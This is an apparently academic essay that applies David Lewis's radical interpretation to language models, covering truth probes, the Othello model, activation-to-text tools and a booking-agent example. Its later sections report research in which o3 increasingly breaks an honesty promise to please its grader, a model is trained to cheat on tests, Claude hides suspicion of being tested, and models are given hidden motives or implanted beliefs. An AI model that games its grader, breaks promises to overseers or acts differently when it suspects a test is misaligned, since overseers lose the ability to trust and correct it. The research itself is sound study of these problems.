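On interpretation A, Karl thinks it probably won't snow and would be mildly disappointed. On B, he expects snow and would be miserable without it. To get from A to B, we multiply the probability of each possible world by 1 + (its value ÷ 3) and divide its value by the same number. An action worth m on A is then worth m ÷ (1 + m/3) on B. This increases whenever m does, so both interpretations rank the actions in the same order.

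The same is true after any evidence, if we value actions as Lewis did in his 1983 account of fit. So B fits Karl exactly as well as A does. Unlike the swap of equivalent worlds, this change affects Karl's opinion about something he will see tomorrow. Naturalness doesn't favor A or B either, because neither interpretation has more natural contents.

Other theorems avoid this but have different problems. Leonard Savage's requires Karl to have preferences about acts that would have the same consequence whatever the world was like. A later version requires only two such acts, but even one is a problem, because its consequence would have to be the same whether a meteorite soon killed everyone or humanity lasted another 200,000 years. Nobody could perform such an act or reasonably think that they could.

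Richard Bradley's version of Jeffrey's theory adds preferences between conditionals. Karl, for example, might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. We can offer him a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but no choice between meals would reveal which conditional he prefers.

Elliott replies that Lewis's theory never depended on these theorems. A person can act as Jeffrey's theory requires without meeting the stronger conditions under which preferences determine a single set of beliefs, and Lewis always expected evidence and reasonableness to help determine what a person believes.

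Elliott also doubts that we can infer preferences simply from what someone would choose if the options were different. Suppose that Karl is cycling and someone is coming toward him in his lane. He would rather change lanes than carry on and let the other cyclist go around him, and he would rather carry on than stop. If he discovered that he couldn't change lanes, he might think that the other cyclist couldn't either. He would then stop, even though he prefers carrying on to stopping. What he would choose depends on what he would learn, so we can't infer his preferences without considering his evidence.

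The trilemma is therefore a good argument against deriving beliefs from preferences alone, but Lewis didn't propose to do that. Underdetermination is still a threat to him, as the snow example shows. To exclude B, an interpreter has to judge that it is unreasonable for someone with Karl's experience to expect snow, for example because it has been mild all week. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that this requires knowing how Karl interpreted his evidence and what he believed before he had it. If Elliott is right, the interpreter can work these out along with everything else, but must still rely on an assumption about what is reasonable.

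### Principles as voters

Hattiangadi (2020), in *Radical Interpretation and The Aggregation Problem*, raises a separate difficulty. Lewis said in 1974 that if no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, we should look for the best compromise. In Hattiangadi's version, as Elliott describes it, three voters rank the interpretations. Ms. Charity ranks them by how reasonable they make Karl's beliefs given his evidence, Ms. Rationalization by how well they explain his behavior, and Ms. Naturalness by how natural their contents are. We then have to combine the three rankings into one.

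Williams's example of "rock", "tree" and "human" shows that majority voting can produce a cycle. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With at least three candidates, no method of combining rankings can do all of the following: produce a consistent result for every set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two candidates only by how the voters rank those two, and avoid letting a single voter always prevail. If the principles provide only rankings, it may not be clear what "the best compromise" means.

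Elliott objects that Ms. Charity and Ms. Rationalization should not be separate voters, because together they ignore what someone would have done given different evidence. Suppose Karl hears thunder and picks up his umbrella. He may want to stay dry, or he may just like carrying it. If he would have left it at home on a clear day, that is a good reason to think he wants to stay dry. But Ms. Charity considers only the evidence Karl actually had, and Ms. Rationalization considers only what he actually did, so neither considers what he would have done on a clear day. Similarly, Karl might be afraid of clowns because he is in a state that would make him run from red noses and silly shoes, even if he never sees any.

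Elliott treats evidence and behavior as two parts of a single causal role, and Lewis's 1983 account of fit already combines them. That leaves fit and humanity as the separate factors. Since humanity serves mainly to break ties, fit can prevail when the two conflict, which avoids Arrow's problem. Giving one voter that priority would be objectionable in an election, but principles of interpretation need not count equally.

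The problem returns on a smaller scale, because the three presumptions that make up the principle of humanity may favor different interpretations, and Lewis gave no rule for combining them.

Exact ties between interpretations may also be rare. Suppose Karl puts his keys in the fridge. An interpretation that gives him a passing wish for cold keys makes better sense of this movement than one on which he was thinking about something else. If the slightest advantage in fit decided the matter, we would have to accept that he wanted cold keys. As Elliott points out, Lewis allowed for ordinary mistakes, so the absent-minded interpretation may fit just as well. But an interpreter then needs some idea of which mistakes are normal, which comes from knowing what people are like.

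## What the insides of language models show about belief

People know from long experience which wishes and mistakes are normal for one another, but nobody has comparable experience with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. However, researchers can examine a language model far more thoroughly than a neuroscientist can examine Karl. They can record all the numbers in it, change any of them, and rerun it from the same starting point.

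A language model predicts text. Given "New Orleans is in", it assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and a good model gives "Louisiana" a high one. It calculates with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which normally stay the same afterwards. Activations are temporary. They form a long list of numbers for each word of the prompt, which the model revises in stages called layers, mixing in information from earlier words. By the last layer, the list for "in" has to contain everything the model uses to predict "Louisiana". Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for mental states in the activations and treat the weights as a store of learned knowledge.

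Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a reason to look inside language models. We can find out whether Karl thinks rain is more likely than snow by letting him choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. We can offer a model the same choice, but we can't pay it, and it isn't clear that it would want the money. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models' behavior was too limited to support an interpretation like Lewis's, since models only produced text. Many models now work as agents that write and run code, so interpreters have more behavior to work with, but they still don't know what a model wants.

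### Four conditions on a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that a model might internally mark sentences as true or false and use the marks to work out what to write. They propose four conditions that such a representation should meet to count as belief-like, and it can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: on questions where the model ought to know the answer, what we read from the representation should mostly be true.
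- Coherence: the readings should be consistent with one another. If "Paris is in France" comes out true, "Paris is not in France" should come out false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading should work for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the representation should guide what the model writes in the way that a belief would.

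Accuracy takes the place of Lewis's Charity here, but it is a cruder standard, since Charity allows for reasonable mistakes such as Karl's trust in red mushrooms. Herrmann and Levinstein considered a standard like Lewis's, on which a model's beliefs should be reasonable given its training text. They rejected it because it is hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable for a model trained on most of the good text on the internet. They allow that it might be the better standard for models trained on specially written text.

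Lewis did not require uniformity, so on his theory a model that tracked truth one way for cities and another way for numbers could still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein agree that it would have beliefs in some sense. They require uniformity for practical purposes, because we want to read a model's opinion on questions whose answers we don't know. None of their conditions concerns how beliefs should change with new evidence, which is half of what fit requires on Elliott's account of Lewis. They leave such a condition for when researchers have better tools.

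### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that takes in a model's activations and predicts something about what the model is processing. To build a probe for truth, researchers collect sentences they have labeled true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary". They run each sentence through the model and record the activations at one layer. They then train the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone, and test it on new sentences.

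Suppose an activation contained two numbers instead of thousands, and that true sentences produced (3, 1) on average and false ones (1, 2). The difference between these averages, (2, −1), is a candidate truth direction. To score an activation, we multiply its first number by 2 and its second by −1, and add the results. The average true sentence scores 5 and the average false one scores 0, so the probe can classify anything above 2.5 as true. The probe is linear because it only multiplies and adds.

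A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about truth, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information. An observer might learn to tell from Karl's tan that the summer has been sunny, but the tan is not Karl's belief that it has been sunny, because it plays no part in his decisions. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change activations along that direction. In the example, they could subtract (2, −1) from the activation for "Paris is in France" to get (1, 2), which looks like the activation for a false sentence. They would then let the model continue from there and see whether its output changed.

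### The search for a truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that were very good at telling true sentences from false ones, but they included no negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Random guessing would give about 50%. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

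Those probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in general. Herrmann and Levinstein think this will remain a risk, because researchers can only use uncontroversial facts as examples. Nearly every true sentence in such a collection is also easy to check online and accepted by most Westerners, so a probe might learn to detect one of those properties instead of truth. Researchers can't use claims like "humans have free will" to tell which property a probe detects, because nobody can confidently label them true or false.

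Burns and colleagues (2022) avoided labels by looking for a coherent representation. If it gives a sentence a probability of 0.9, for example, it should give the negation 0.1. This requirement applies even to sentences whose truth we don't know, such as "there are an even number of stars in the Milky Way". But Herrmann and Levinstein found this method fragile too, and they argue that coherence is too weak a test on its own. For instance, the property of being true according to some detailed fiction is also coherent, and we don't want a probe that tracks that property.

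Marks and Tegmark then found that, in large enough models, true and false statements separate along a straight line in the activations. They also asked a model whether a statement was true or false, altered its activations so that it represented a true statement as false or the reverse, and checked how the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" changed. But for statements about cities, the line pointed in one direction when the statements were positive and in another when they were negative. One of their explanations was that a model might represent the truth of various types of statements without having a single feature for truth.

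*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede 2026) describes a neater account from Bürger and colleagues, which has two directions. One tracks truth in general, and the other is sensitive to polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. The table gives each sentence a simplified score of 1 or −1 on each direction and assumes that the polarity-sensitive score reverses for negated sentences.

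| Sentence | True? | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rome is the capital of France | No | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Rome is not the capital of France | Yes | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | No | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Training a probe only on affirmative sentences doesn't determine which direction it will use, so it may well use the sum of the truth direction and the polarity-sensitive direction. It will then classify affirmative sentences perfectly and negated ones at chance, which is roughly what happened with the early probes. This doesn't explain why training on some negated sentences failed to help them, since that should have led a probe to ignore the polarity-sensitive direction.

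Bürger and colleagues found that the general direction also works for new kinds of statement and for topics the probe was not trained on. So accuracy and coherence look much better than they did in 2023. How well the findings meet the uniformity condition depends on how we count. A single direction generalizes, but the model also has another that correlates with truth in half of its sentences and with falsehood in the other half. Friedman and Duede think a mind with a truth direction that mostly went unused would be very unlike our own. For Lewis, that difference would not prevent a system from having beliefs.

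### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

The evidence on use is the weakest. In Marks and Tegmark's intervention, the model's task was to state whether a sentence was true, and a state that meant only "the answer here is True" might have produced the same result. A belief should also affect what a model does in tasks other than judging truth. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a test that might be better. A model reads that it is raining and that it can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity. If it then chooses the newspaper, that is evidence that the representation was guiding the choice.

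These results are hard to interpret because what a believer does also depends on what it wants. A model that aims to inform people and one that aims to deceive them will both do better with true beliefs, but they will write very different things. When researchers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, they know that it should now predict "is" instead of "are". They can't predict the effect of changing a belief in the same way unless they already know the model's goals. Friedman and Duede report that Goldstein and Levinstein found the recent evidence unclear on whether models use such representations.

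Friedman and Duede add that a state could meet all four conditions without being a belief. For the length of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, reason consistently from that claim and act on it, without believing it. We tell acceptance from belief by changing the stakes or the setting and seeing whether the person still treats the claim as true. Training a probe on one set of labeled sentences doesn't include this test.

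Testing use is also difficult because a model doesn't seem to keep each fact in one place. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off individual neurons (the small calculating units inside each layer) or moved their outputs to other layers, and found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. In one model, a single neuron helps to produce "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This overlap resembles Lewis's map more than his page of writing. But the neurons involved in a fact generally represent concepts related to it, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are spread out but still readable.

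### What the Othello model represents

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player who places a disc that traps a line of the opponent's discs flips that line to their own color, so the position depends on all the earlier moves. In an experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to produce legal moves with high probability. It can't have done so by storing positions, as Blockhead would, because there are far too many.

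Li and colleagues trained probes to guess from the activations whether each square was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, although the model had never received a description of the board. This accuracy required nonlinear probes, which can combine activations in more complicated ways than a weighted sum. Nanda and colleagues then relabeled the discs as "mine", for those belonging to the player about to move, and "yours", for the opponent's. With these labels, a linear probe was enough.

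We can define either pair of labels in terms of the other. A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is. So "black" means "mine on Black's turns and yours on White's", and "mine" means "black on Black's turns and white on White's". Green and grue are related in the same way, with the date in place of the turn. Both descriptions imply the same legal moves, so the model's play gives us no reason to prefer either.

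The model's insides can show whether it represents a disc as "mine" or as "black". Suppose that some direction in the model's activations has a high value for our black disc when Black is about to move and a low value one turn later. The direction stands for the same thing on every turn if we read it as "mine", but we have to reverse our reading after each move if we read it as "black". The uniformity condition excludes the second reading because, as Herrmann and Levinstein say, a direction whose meaning flips with the subject would need a different method of reading for each subject. The same consideration counted against the swapped interpretation of Karl and the box.

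The example also shows that an interpreter's sense of what is natural can be wrong. Black and white are the obvious categories to someone looking at the board, but they are less useful to a system that only has to find the next legal move, because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players if the discs are described as mine and yours. Friedman and Duede take the case as a warning that researchers tend to find the concepts they look for. In this case, though, researchers corrected the mistake with more detailed evidence.

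Researchers can check whether a model uses its representation of a game board more easily than whether it uses a representation of truth, because a game-playing model has only one task. If they change the model's representation of a square, they can work out from the rules which moves should become legal. They can't do the same for a chatbot's belief that Paris is in France, because a chatbot has no fixed task.

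### Changing a belief to find a desire

If we could change one of Karl's beliefs and leave his desires alone, we could learn something about what he wants from how his behavior changed. Researchers can try this with a language model by retraining it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to study a problem in reinforcement learning, where an automatic grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers and users want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people want.

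Telling a model that its grader and its users want different things turned out to be a poor test, because the model may disbelieve the claim or suspect a trick. In one case, a model's written reasoning concluded that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. By that reasoning, it served the users in order to please the grader, and an observer who saw only its choices would get this combination of belief and desire wrong.

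So the researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it further. They generated thousands of documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, that described a world in which, for example, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described what the grader and the users preferred but never how AI models responded to those preferences, because a model might simply have imitated such descriptions.

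Højmark and colleagues had first tried changing beliefs about one party at a time in models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, but this failed to reveal which party it was. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional European law favored a certain style of code, inferred that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. Changing one belief had changed another, as we would expect from Lewis's holism about belief. Setting two parties against each other removed this confusion, because the documents left nothing to infer about the rival party. On short programming tasks, the improved method correctly identified whether each model aimed to please the grader, the users or the leadership.

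They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, a model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest and can complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Believes grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
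|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise less often in the right-hand column, whereas it should have broken it more often there if it had mainly cared what the leadership wanted. A belief about the grader changed the rate by 78 percentage points, compared with 16 early in training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the model also increasingly followed the grader on harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. Its preferences between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 points.

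These results come about as close as any so far to separating a model's desires from its beliefs, but they rest on several assumptions. One is that the documents produced beliefs. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Slocum and colleagues, who found that claims implanted this way affect related tasks, survive hostile questioning and have internal representations close to those of genuine facts. In some settings, though, the models often failed to recall the claims. Another assumption is that the documents left desires unchanged. Both sets made the early version break its promise less often than before, probably because they kept mentioning honesty. Comparing the two copies removes effects that both sets of documents share, but not effects that only one set has.

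The method also assumes that a model acts on its beliefs in a roughly sensible way. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed agent, which hates pleasing the grader but is bad at avoiding it, would produce the same numbers as a model that wants to please the grader and is good at it. Finally, Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it to avoid being changed. Both will follow the grader as long as it has power over them.

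Højmark and colleagues summarize other evidence about graders, which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found in the activations of Claude Fable 5. Using probes, Anthropic found that the model represents tasks that are easier to cheat on differently from other tasks. When researchers pushed its activations away from its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward in training. This is better evidence that the model uses a representation than the interventions on truth provide, because nobody had asked the model about its grader. But the representation may not amount to a belief with a definite content.

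### Turning activations into text

A probe can only detect what its makers trained it to detect. Newer tools turn a model's activations into words. Some do this by calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one such tool, the Jacobian lens, as a way to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Their improved version more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Other tools use a second language model to interpret the activations. *LatentQA* presents a system that answers open-ended questions about activations after training on activations paired with questions and answers.

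Supplying the right answers for that training is difficult, because nobody knows in general what an activation represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need those answers. It starts with two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short passage of text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction, the trained pairs score between 0.6 and 0.8.

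This score doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two copies could in principle settle on a private code in which "rabbit" stood for something else. To discourage this, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of the text that the activations came from, and then penalize the pair if the writing drifts too far. Because this only discourages a private code, one still has to check whether the words mean what they appear to mean.

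Researchers can test a text description of a model's activations by editing the description and seeing whether the model's output changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the description of its activations already mentioned rabbits, and it ended the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as a line that ended in an explanation of its own joke. So the description captured something that influenced the model, though only roughly.

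A reading of a model's activations is also much more credible if it helps to find an independent cause than if it merely sounds plausible. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The text read from its activations suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

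The readings also contain false details about the prompt. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. These errors usually fit the prompt's theme. For a passage that mentions a royal dynasty, for example, the reading may include a king who does not appear in the passage. We can catch these errors by checking the prompt, but we have no similar record of a model's beliefs.

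This matters most for detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, which Anthropic's researchers particularly want to do. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the readings showed signs of this suspicion in 16% of cases, although Claude never voiced it. The readings showed the same signs on 26% of the problems in a popular programming benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations.

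Since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check these readings against the model's actual beliefs, they checked whether the readings varied as expected. They predicted that signs of suspicion would be more common in tests than in real conversations, and would become rarer when researchers rewrote a test to be more realistic. Both predictions held. But to make them, the researchers had to assume that the model believes what its evidence makes reasonable, and so is more suspicious of an artificial-looking situation than an ordinary one. This assumption is Lewis's Principle of Charity, and the researchers still needed it even with complete access to the model's activations.

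Anthropic also tested whether the readings help investigators find a hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude to have dozens of strange habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, that all came from one motive. Automated investigators using the readings identified the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts, but those using other tools did so in less than 3%.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, argues that such tools are becoming more necessary. Lindsey notes that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more and more. The team has therefore moved away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, and toward work that could improve safety within about 18 months. It has had more success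 translating activations into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on this method. But Lindsey does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

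## Whether an interpreter of an AI system must look inside

Anthropic's researchers had every number inside Claude and still had to assume that it would suspect what a reasonable reader would suspect. One could conclude that looking inside adds little, or that the researchers need better tools. The dispute is hard to judge because people who say that an interpreter must look inside an AI system could mean any of these things:

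- Internal facts help an interpreter find out what the system believes.
- Internal facts are part of what makes an interpretation of the system correct.
- Internal facts are enough, without any others, to make one interpretation correct.

Suppose we want to know whether Karl is married. A ring on his finger helps us find out, but he would still be married without it. His signature in the register is part of what makes him married, but it isn't enough because someone else had to sign too.

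### Explaining a model by its beliefs

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that interpretationists can credit language models with beliefs without looking inside them. On their definition of interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. A good explanation makes accurate, easily derived predictions about many kinds of situation. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground explains little, because we have no independent way of telling when an apple wants this. Saying that a person wants coffee explains more, since we can predict that someone who has just had a lot of coffee will turn down another cup.

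Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what else is true of Lu. It may answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation based on the model's weights would be correct, but nobody could use it to work out the answer in advance. If we suppose that the model believes what we told it, we can predict most of what it will write, including some of its mistakes. For example, if it makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, it will probably put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if it kept contradicting itself about Lu, attributing the belief to it would not help us predict its answers, and we should stop doing so.

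Lederman and Mahowald don't expect better knowledge of a model's insides to weaken this argument, because they think explanations of how a model works inside will be about as hard to use as neuroscientific explanations of people. But they judge an explanation partly by comparing it with the alternatives. They deny that ELIZA, a simple chatbot program from the 1960s, has beliefs, because an explanation that treats it as a lookup table is more accurate and predicts its mistakes. We would usually learn of such an explanation by finding out how the program works. So an interpretationist has a reason to look inside a system even if they deny that a belief must correspond to any particular inner state.

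Their other argument is about names. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who criticized the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. A photocopy of Robespierre's name refers to him because people already used that name for him, but nobody had called him Marion Starlight. On a standard theory, a new name refers to someone only if whoever introduces it intends it to, so the example is some evidence that the model has intentions. A reader's interpretation doesn't seem enough to make the name refer, because a reader could also find a meaning in letters that the wind had formed in sand, and those letters mean nothing.

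Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reason in the opposite direction in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They agree that a model's words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meanings. But they think models can't plausibly have those intentions, so they conclude that the words are meaningless. The example of Marion Starlight will therefore persuade only people who are more confident that the name refers to Robespierre than that the model has no intentions.

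In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers avoids part of this dispute by talking about quasi-beliefs. A system quasi-believes that it is raining if we can interpret its behavior, by an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes it is raining. Interpretationists define belief in the same way, but Chalmers leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a belief. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) gives the example of Claude, which seems to quasi-believe that animal welfare is important. Internal facts can't be part of what makes this attribution true, because the definition mentions only behavior.

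### Representations and dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein think that a system with beliefs and desires needs both internal representations of the world and dispositions to act, and they look for evidence of each separately. They test models' representations against five theories. Depending on the theory, inner states must carry information about the world, cause the system's behavior, support sensible reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, or arise from a process like natural selection. They think models do well on all five. For example, training keeps changes to the weights that reduce errors, much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals survive. If they are right, a theory like Williams's, on which perceptions get their content from their functions, could apply to a language model too.

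They are less sure about dispositions to act. One worry is that a model can only produce text. They reply that people also do a lot by writing, and that some models already control robot arms.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability a more serious threat. A small change in the wording of a question can produce a very different answer, which is odd for a system pursuing a goal. Perhaps each conversation involves a different agent with its own goals. Or perhaps there is a single agent that always wants to please the user and often says things it doesn't believe. They find some signs of planning in games. GPT-4, for instance, asked for a smaller share in a bargaining game if it had previously played the person making the offer. But they conclude that the evidence is not decisive, and it comes from models now several generations old.

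They add that complete access to a model's insides makes the question easier for representationalists, who hold that a belief is an internal representation with the right role, than for interpretationists. But access doesn't remove the problem of instability, because a representation that guides the model's behavior under one wording but not another doesn't clearly have the role of a belief.

### Solving for beliefs from the computation

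Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts Davidson's interpreter, who has only behavior to go on, with Lewis's, who has all the physical facts. For AI he proposes computational interpretation, in which the interpreter works out a system's attitudes from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. He thinks this is closer to a real-life task than Lewis's.

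Chalmers's goal is thought logging, which means automatically recording what a system believes and wants over time. During a game of chess, the log might record the goal of winning and a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will achieve it. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because a system in which the concepts of killing and of humans are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete thought could be something the system wants, expects, or is supposing for the sake of argument.

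According to Chalmers, most theories of what gives a mental state its content rely on what the state carries information about, how the system uses it, or both. These correspond roughly to the causes and effects in Lewis's causal roles. Meng and colleagues found a layer that seemed crucial to one model's representation of the Eiffel Tower's location, and edited it so that the model put the tower in Rome. The edited state had only some of the effects of a belief that the tower is in Rome. The model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when it had to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome.

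Chalmers admits that nobody has a complete theory of how computational facts determine a state's content. Without one, we could not turn even a perfect record of the computation into a thought log.

### The case for testing behavior first

Friedman and Duede think that research on models' beliefs too often starts with the model's internals, before its behavior. A probe, they argue, can't distinguish belief from mere acceptance, as when a lawyer accepts her client's innocence without necessarily believing in it. They add that nobody would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather, and they give an example from neuroscience. Researchers found the mechanism by which certain electric fish filter signals only after they had watched the fish hunt and learned which signals came from prey.

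On their approach, a model's environment is a conversation, and its behavior is what it writes and which tools it uses. Experimenters can vary its training, its standing instructions, the prompt, the tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They should look for severe tests, which the model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false.

One of their examples comes from Geng and colleagues, who asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics and then watched whether they chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models debated such questions or read about them, their stated opinions changed and their choices changed accordingly. People deciding how to use a model can learn from this without settling whether it has beliefs.

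Friedman and Duede accept that work on internal mechanisms is worth pursuing, but they don't consider it the main way to find out what a system believes. They make a good case that a probe trained in one setting is weak evidence of belief. But behavioral evidence has a similar weakness. Changing the stakes separates belief from acceptance only if the model thinks the new stakes are real, and Claude's activations showed signs that it suspected tests when it hadn't said so. Researchers can also combine the methods by running the same probe while they vary the stakes.

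### What a booking agent does and what it has to go on

Lewis's questions are easier to answer for a particular system. Suppose a travel company runs an agent built on a language model. The agent reads customers' emails, searches timetables, buys tickets, and keeps a file of notes that it rereads before each task. One note says that Ms. Okafor has a meeting in Leeds at noon on Friday. She asks for a ticket, and the agent buys one for a train that arrives at 10:50.

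The network's raw behavior can't include buying a ticket, for the same reason that Karl's can't include signing a check. Other software picks each word at random, according to the network's probabilities, and turns certain strings of words into orders on a rail company's website. If the network gives one train a probability of 0.9 and a later one 0.1, the same state will occasionally lead to a ticket for the later train. We could treat the random pick as a slip between decision and movement, like a trembling hand. We could also count the probabilities as the behavior, but then we would have to explain why an agent that thinks one train is better doesn't always choose it.

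Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act. Lewis treated Karl's talk as more behavior to explain, and we can treat this reasoning the same way instead of reading it as a list of beliefs. Chalmers points out that it is often an inaccurate and incomplete account of why a model answered as it did. But the network takes this text as input, so the reasoning also affects what the agent does next.

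The agent's evidence about the trip is the text it has received: the email, the timetable and its notes. Its training is harder to classify. We could count the training text as evidence too, like everything Karl has ever seen. Or we could say that training fixed the opinions the agent starts with, which Lewis called C, and that only the text it receives while working is evidence. On the second view, an interpretation fits if the agent would do what C and V recommend after any such text. We can check much more of what fit requires for the agent than for Karl, because we can restart the agent from the same point with a different email as often as we like, but we can't rerun Karl's morning with a different letter in the mail.

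Fit also requires that evidence leave V unchanged, and this is harder to ensure. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, language models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If an email begins "You are a clerk who loathes trains", the agent may book a bus. It may still want to do as the user asks and have learned something about what the user would like, or the email may have turned it into a different agent with different desires. We could get some evidence by making the bus arrive too late for the meeting, since an agent that wants to help Ms. Okafor should then hesitate.

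### Which state plays the role of its beliefs

In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the best candidate for a belief in a language agent is a sentence in its written memory. Chalmers looks in the network, where the weights would hold standing beliefs and the activations would hold the system's current judgments. Both could be right about the booking agent. It relies on its notes for the time of the meeting, but they don't include the fact that Leeds is in England, so it must rely on the network for that.

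We can test whether the note plays the role of a belief by changing "noon" to "ten". If it does, the agent should choose an earlier train, suggest a hotel for the night before, and perhaps warn Ms. Okafor about a tight connection. In Blockhead's table, by contrast, altering the entry about the train changed only one remark.

But the note has these effects only while the network reads it and relies on it. If Ms. Okafor writes that the meeting has moved to two o'clock, the agent may plan for that time while the note still lists noon. The note is then like an old entry in Karl's diary. Lewis assigned content to the whole system, so he wouldn't have to choose between the file and the network. An interpreter who read only the file could be wrong about the agent, and the activations might show which notes the agent relies on.

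### What kind of thing the agent is

The agent's kind matters when one of its states has unusual effects. Suppose that in most conversations on the same network, an activation pattern, T, arises when the text looks staged and leads the model to remark that it may be in a test. In this conversation, T arises when Ms. Okafor's email comes in, but it would not lead to that remark, whatever she wrote next. Whether the agent suspects a test then depends on which kind we judge it by.

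| Kind | Other members | What T typically does in them | Does the agent suspect a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | All conversations on the same weights | Leads to remarks about tests | Yes |
| Model family | Conversations on related networks | Varies, and some may have no matching pattern | Unclear |
| Character (a polite booking clerk) | All conversations in which some network plays this clerk | Nothing, if the clerk never mentions tests | No |
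| This conversation | The same conversation with different emails | Nothing | No |

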